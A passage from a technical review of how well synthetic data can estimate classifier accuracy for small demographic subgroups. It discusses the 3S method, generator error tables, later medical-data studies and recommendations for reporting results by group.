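The interval is the average score plus or minus two standard deviations across several generators trained from different random starts. This applies the Deep Generative Ensemble from the Mexican experiment to testing instead of training.

The method can help with small groups because the generator learns how variables relate across everyone and applies those relations to the group, though it adds no information about the group beyond the test records. The test set from Adult, for example, had only two Black people aged 65 to 80. If age, education and hours worked relate to income in much the same way for them as for other groups, the generator can use the other groups' records to fill in the gaps.

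The researchers tested 3S on Adult, Brazilian Covid-19 records, and three other medical and financial datasets. They split the data into a training set of about 8,400 records, a test set of about 2,100 and a reference set of about 19,600, and treated accuracy on the reference set as the true accuracy. For small groups, estimates from the synthetic data were closer to the reference than estimates from the real test records. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error was 11.9 points with 3S and 20.3 with the real test records.

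The average error of 20.3 points is puzzling. It covers only intersections with at least 100 people, and for groups of that size chance alone would give an average error of at most four points. If the minimum applied to the reference set instead, a group of 100 would have only about 11 people in the test set, but chance would still explain only 10 to 12 points. The ratio between the two methods may therefore overstate the benefit.

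Over 20 random splits, intervals from ensembles of five or ten generators were narrower than bootstrap intervals from the real test set and contained the reference accuracy more often. The ensembles take five or ten times as much computing.

### Are generators good enough for small groups?

Most experiments so far suggest that generators are least reliable for the groups that 3S is meant to test. Some evidence comes from an appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), which reports the average error of 3S for five racial groups in Adult with three different generators. The last column shows the error expected by chance in a real test set of 2,100 people if the classifier's accuracy were 80%. All figures are in percentage points.

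| Group's share | CTGAN | Normalising flow | TVAE | Real test set, chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 | 0.8 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 | 7.0 |

With CTGAN, the synthetic estimates for the 3% and 1% groups had smaller errors than chance would cause in estimates from the real test records. But for the 9% group, who are Black people judging by Adult's make-up, the error was 17.6 points, about eight times what the real test records would give. The other two generators were much worse for every group, although the researchers trained all three with the same settings, which may not have suited them equally.

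The main argument for testing on synthetic people is that the generator only has to be less wrong than a test on a handful of real people. If a model's accuracy on a group is *p*, an estimate from *n* real people has a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy, a synthetic estimate that is off by five points is typically closer than a real test with fewer than 64 people. An estimate that is off by two points is closer than a real test with fewer than 400 people, and one that is off by 17.6 points is closer only than a test with five or fewer.

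This reply is correct but incomplete, because the user doesn't know how large the generator's error is. Generating more rows doesn't reduce that error, and an ensemble doesn't necessarily reveal it, because its interval measures only how much the generators' results differ. The error for the 9% group had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across runs, so the generators probably all shared the same error. The ensemble's intervals did widen to 10 to 20 points when the researchers reduced groups to fewer than ten test records. They take this as a sign to collect more real data.

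3S has a further weakness when the classifier was also trained on synthetic data. In the opening section's invented example, the generator gave 60% of minority graduates a high income instead of 30%. A similar generator fitted to the test records would probably repeat the mistake, and a classifier that had learned it would score well, so the synthetic test could hide the subgroup loss it was supposed to measure. 3S is safer for evaluating a model trained on real records, which is how it was originally tested.

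### Later tests

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tried a similar idea on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III and a larger US database, eICU. They defined 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. For each group, they used 80% of the records as the reference and the other 20% as a small real test set. They then compared the AUROC errors from the small test set with those from a large synthetic one.

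| Prediction task | Mean error, small real test set | Mean error, best generator | Groups where the best generator had the smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The best generator was a diffusion model that the researchers had modified for testing. Two unmodified diffusion models had the smaller error in only 44% to 72% of groups.

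These results are probably too favourable, because Ibrahim and colleagues took the reference records from the generator's own training set. A hospital that needs the method would have only the small test set to train the generator on. The remaining error, which averages 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC, is also too large for the method to detect losses of one to three points, like those with AIM in the census experiment.

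*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates classifiers' error rates on ordinary tabular data, but only for the population as a whole. On a bank's marketing records, eight classifiers had true error rates of 9% to 12%, while the estimates from CTGAN's synthetic rows were 18% to 24%. On the Adult dataset, the CTGAN estimates were within three percentage points of the true rates. CTGAN had again trained on the reference records, so its estimates would probably be worse in practice.

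Their own method selects synthetic rows instead of using them all. When the classifier gets a real test row wrong, the method gives priority to nearby synthetic rows that the classifier also gets wrong. The resulting error estimates were at most 4.5 points below the true error on all three real datasets. A bootstrap from 500 real test rows did badly in comparison, but they had deliberately given those rows the wrong proportion of outcomes. Reweighting the rows to the true proportions might have fixed much of the problem. Nobody appears to have tried the selection method on small groups.

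The only test that looked for a crossover point used chest scans, not tables. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), by Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, found that synthetic scans gave more accurate estimates of performance for groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, and real scans did so for larger groups. Performance was measured by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The average error in the smaller groups was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones, while in the larger groups it was 0.178 with synthetic images and 0.070 with real ones. The real test set had about 90 images per patient, so 1,500 images come from roughly 17 people. Much of the reference set had again been used to train the generator. The threshold may well be different for tables, but a crossover at a few dozen people would be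 consistent with the arithmetic above.

### What to report

Several papers from 2026 recommend how to report results by group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, which covers survey respondents simulated by language models, has the most complete list. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues ask researchers to specify the groups before validation, set an acceptable discrepancy before looking at the results, and report the uncertainty for each group. They also ask researchers to keep the test outcomes out of every earlier stage, including the choice of prompts and model settings.

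These rules are easy to apply to synthetic tables. The acceptable discrepancy corresponds to the tolerance in Andrey and colleagues' definition of disparate impact, but a publisher should also limit each group's loss, since losses can be equal across groups and still be large. Because outcomes are kept out of earlier stages, a publisher who tries 50 generator settings can't use the final test records to choose among them.

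Kutzner and colleagues also ask for a declared baseline, such as each group's base rate, instead of a comparison with chance. Such a baseline would have exposed the PATE-GAN classifier that predicted a low income for almost every woman in Adult. They ask for a calibration check within each group as well. If a classifier gives 100 members of a group a 30% risk, about 30 of them should have the outcome.

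Hassanat and colleagues recommend comparing any method that adds synthetic rows with three alternatives that add none: doing nothing, weighting the rare outcome more heavily, and changing the classifier's cutoff. Across 91 methods and three kinds of classifier, the median improvement in F1 score over the best of these alternatives was less than 0.01, and calibration got worse in 77% to 93% of cases.

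For each group, a useful report would give the group's definition, the number of real people used for training and testing, the range of synthetic counts across seeds, both models' performance, and the loss in performance with its uncertainty interval. Publishing the counts of people on whom the two models differ would let readers repeat the paired test. For very small groups, these numbers can reveal information about individuals. Differential privacy applied to the generator doesn't cover results calculated from real test records, so the publisher may have to add noise to those results or merge groups.

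### Without the real records

Most people who download a synthetic table can't carry out these steps because they have no real records. Their best option is to send the publisher the classifier code, the group definitions and the tolerance, and ask staff with access to run both models on held-out real records and return the results by group. The Czech health system already works this way for database queries.

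A researcher can still compare group shares with published totals, such as census counts by age, sex and race, without the publisher's help. This can reveal that people are missing from a group, but not that the records in it are unrealistic. If the publisher has released several synthetic tables, the researcher can train a classifier on each one and see how much the predictions for a group vary. Wide variation is a clear sign that the predictions are unreliable, but close agreement is little evidence that they are accurate.

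Scores on held-back synthetic rows can be too high or too low, as the Mexican study found, and their intervals are also misleading. Bi and colleagues describe research in which standard analyses of synthetic data gave badly miscalibrated intervals because they ignored the uncertainty in the generator. Testing on a million synthetic rows would make the interval very narrow but the score no more accurate.

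A second real dataset may supply a column that the first lacks, if the two share other columns. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers a bank that has loan records but doesn't know its applicants' race. The bank can take a separate dataset that records race and occupation, combine it with its own records through occupation, and generate complete test rows. In the paper's experiments, fairness measures on such rows were close to those on real data. But if occupation is the only shared column, neither dataset shows how race relates to income among people with the same job. The bank then has to assume a relationship, and a wrong assumption would cause errors much like MST's mistakes about Black women's incomes. More shared columns make the assumption less risky.

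The last option is to collect real cases. A hospital that wants to use a classifier trained on synthetic records could run it for a while without acting on its predictions and record what happens to each patient. If the classifier is right for about 80% of a group, the hospital needs 200 members of that group to estimate its accuracy to within 5.5 points. Measuring the subgroup loss would still require a model trained on real records, but a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier mostly needs to know how often it is right for its own patients.
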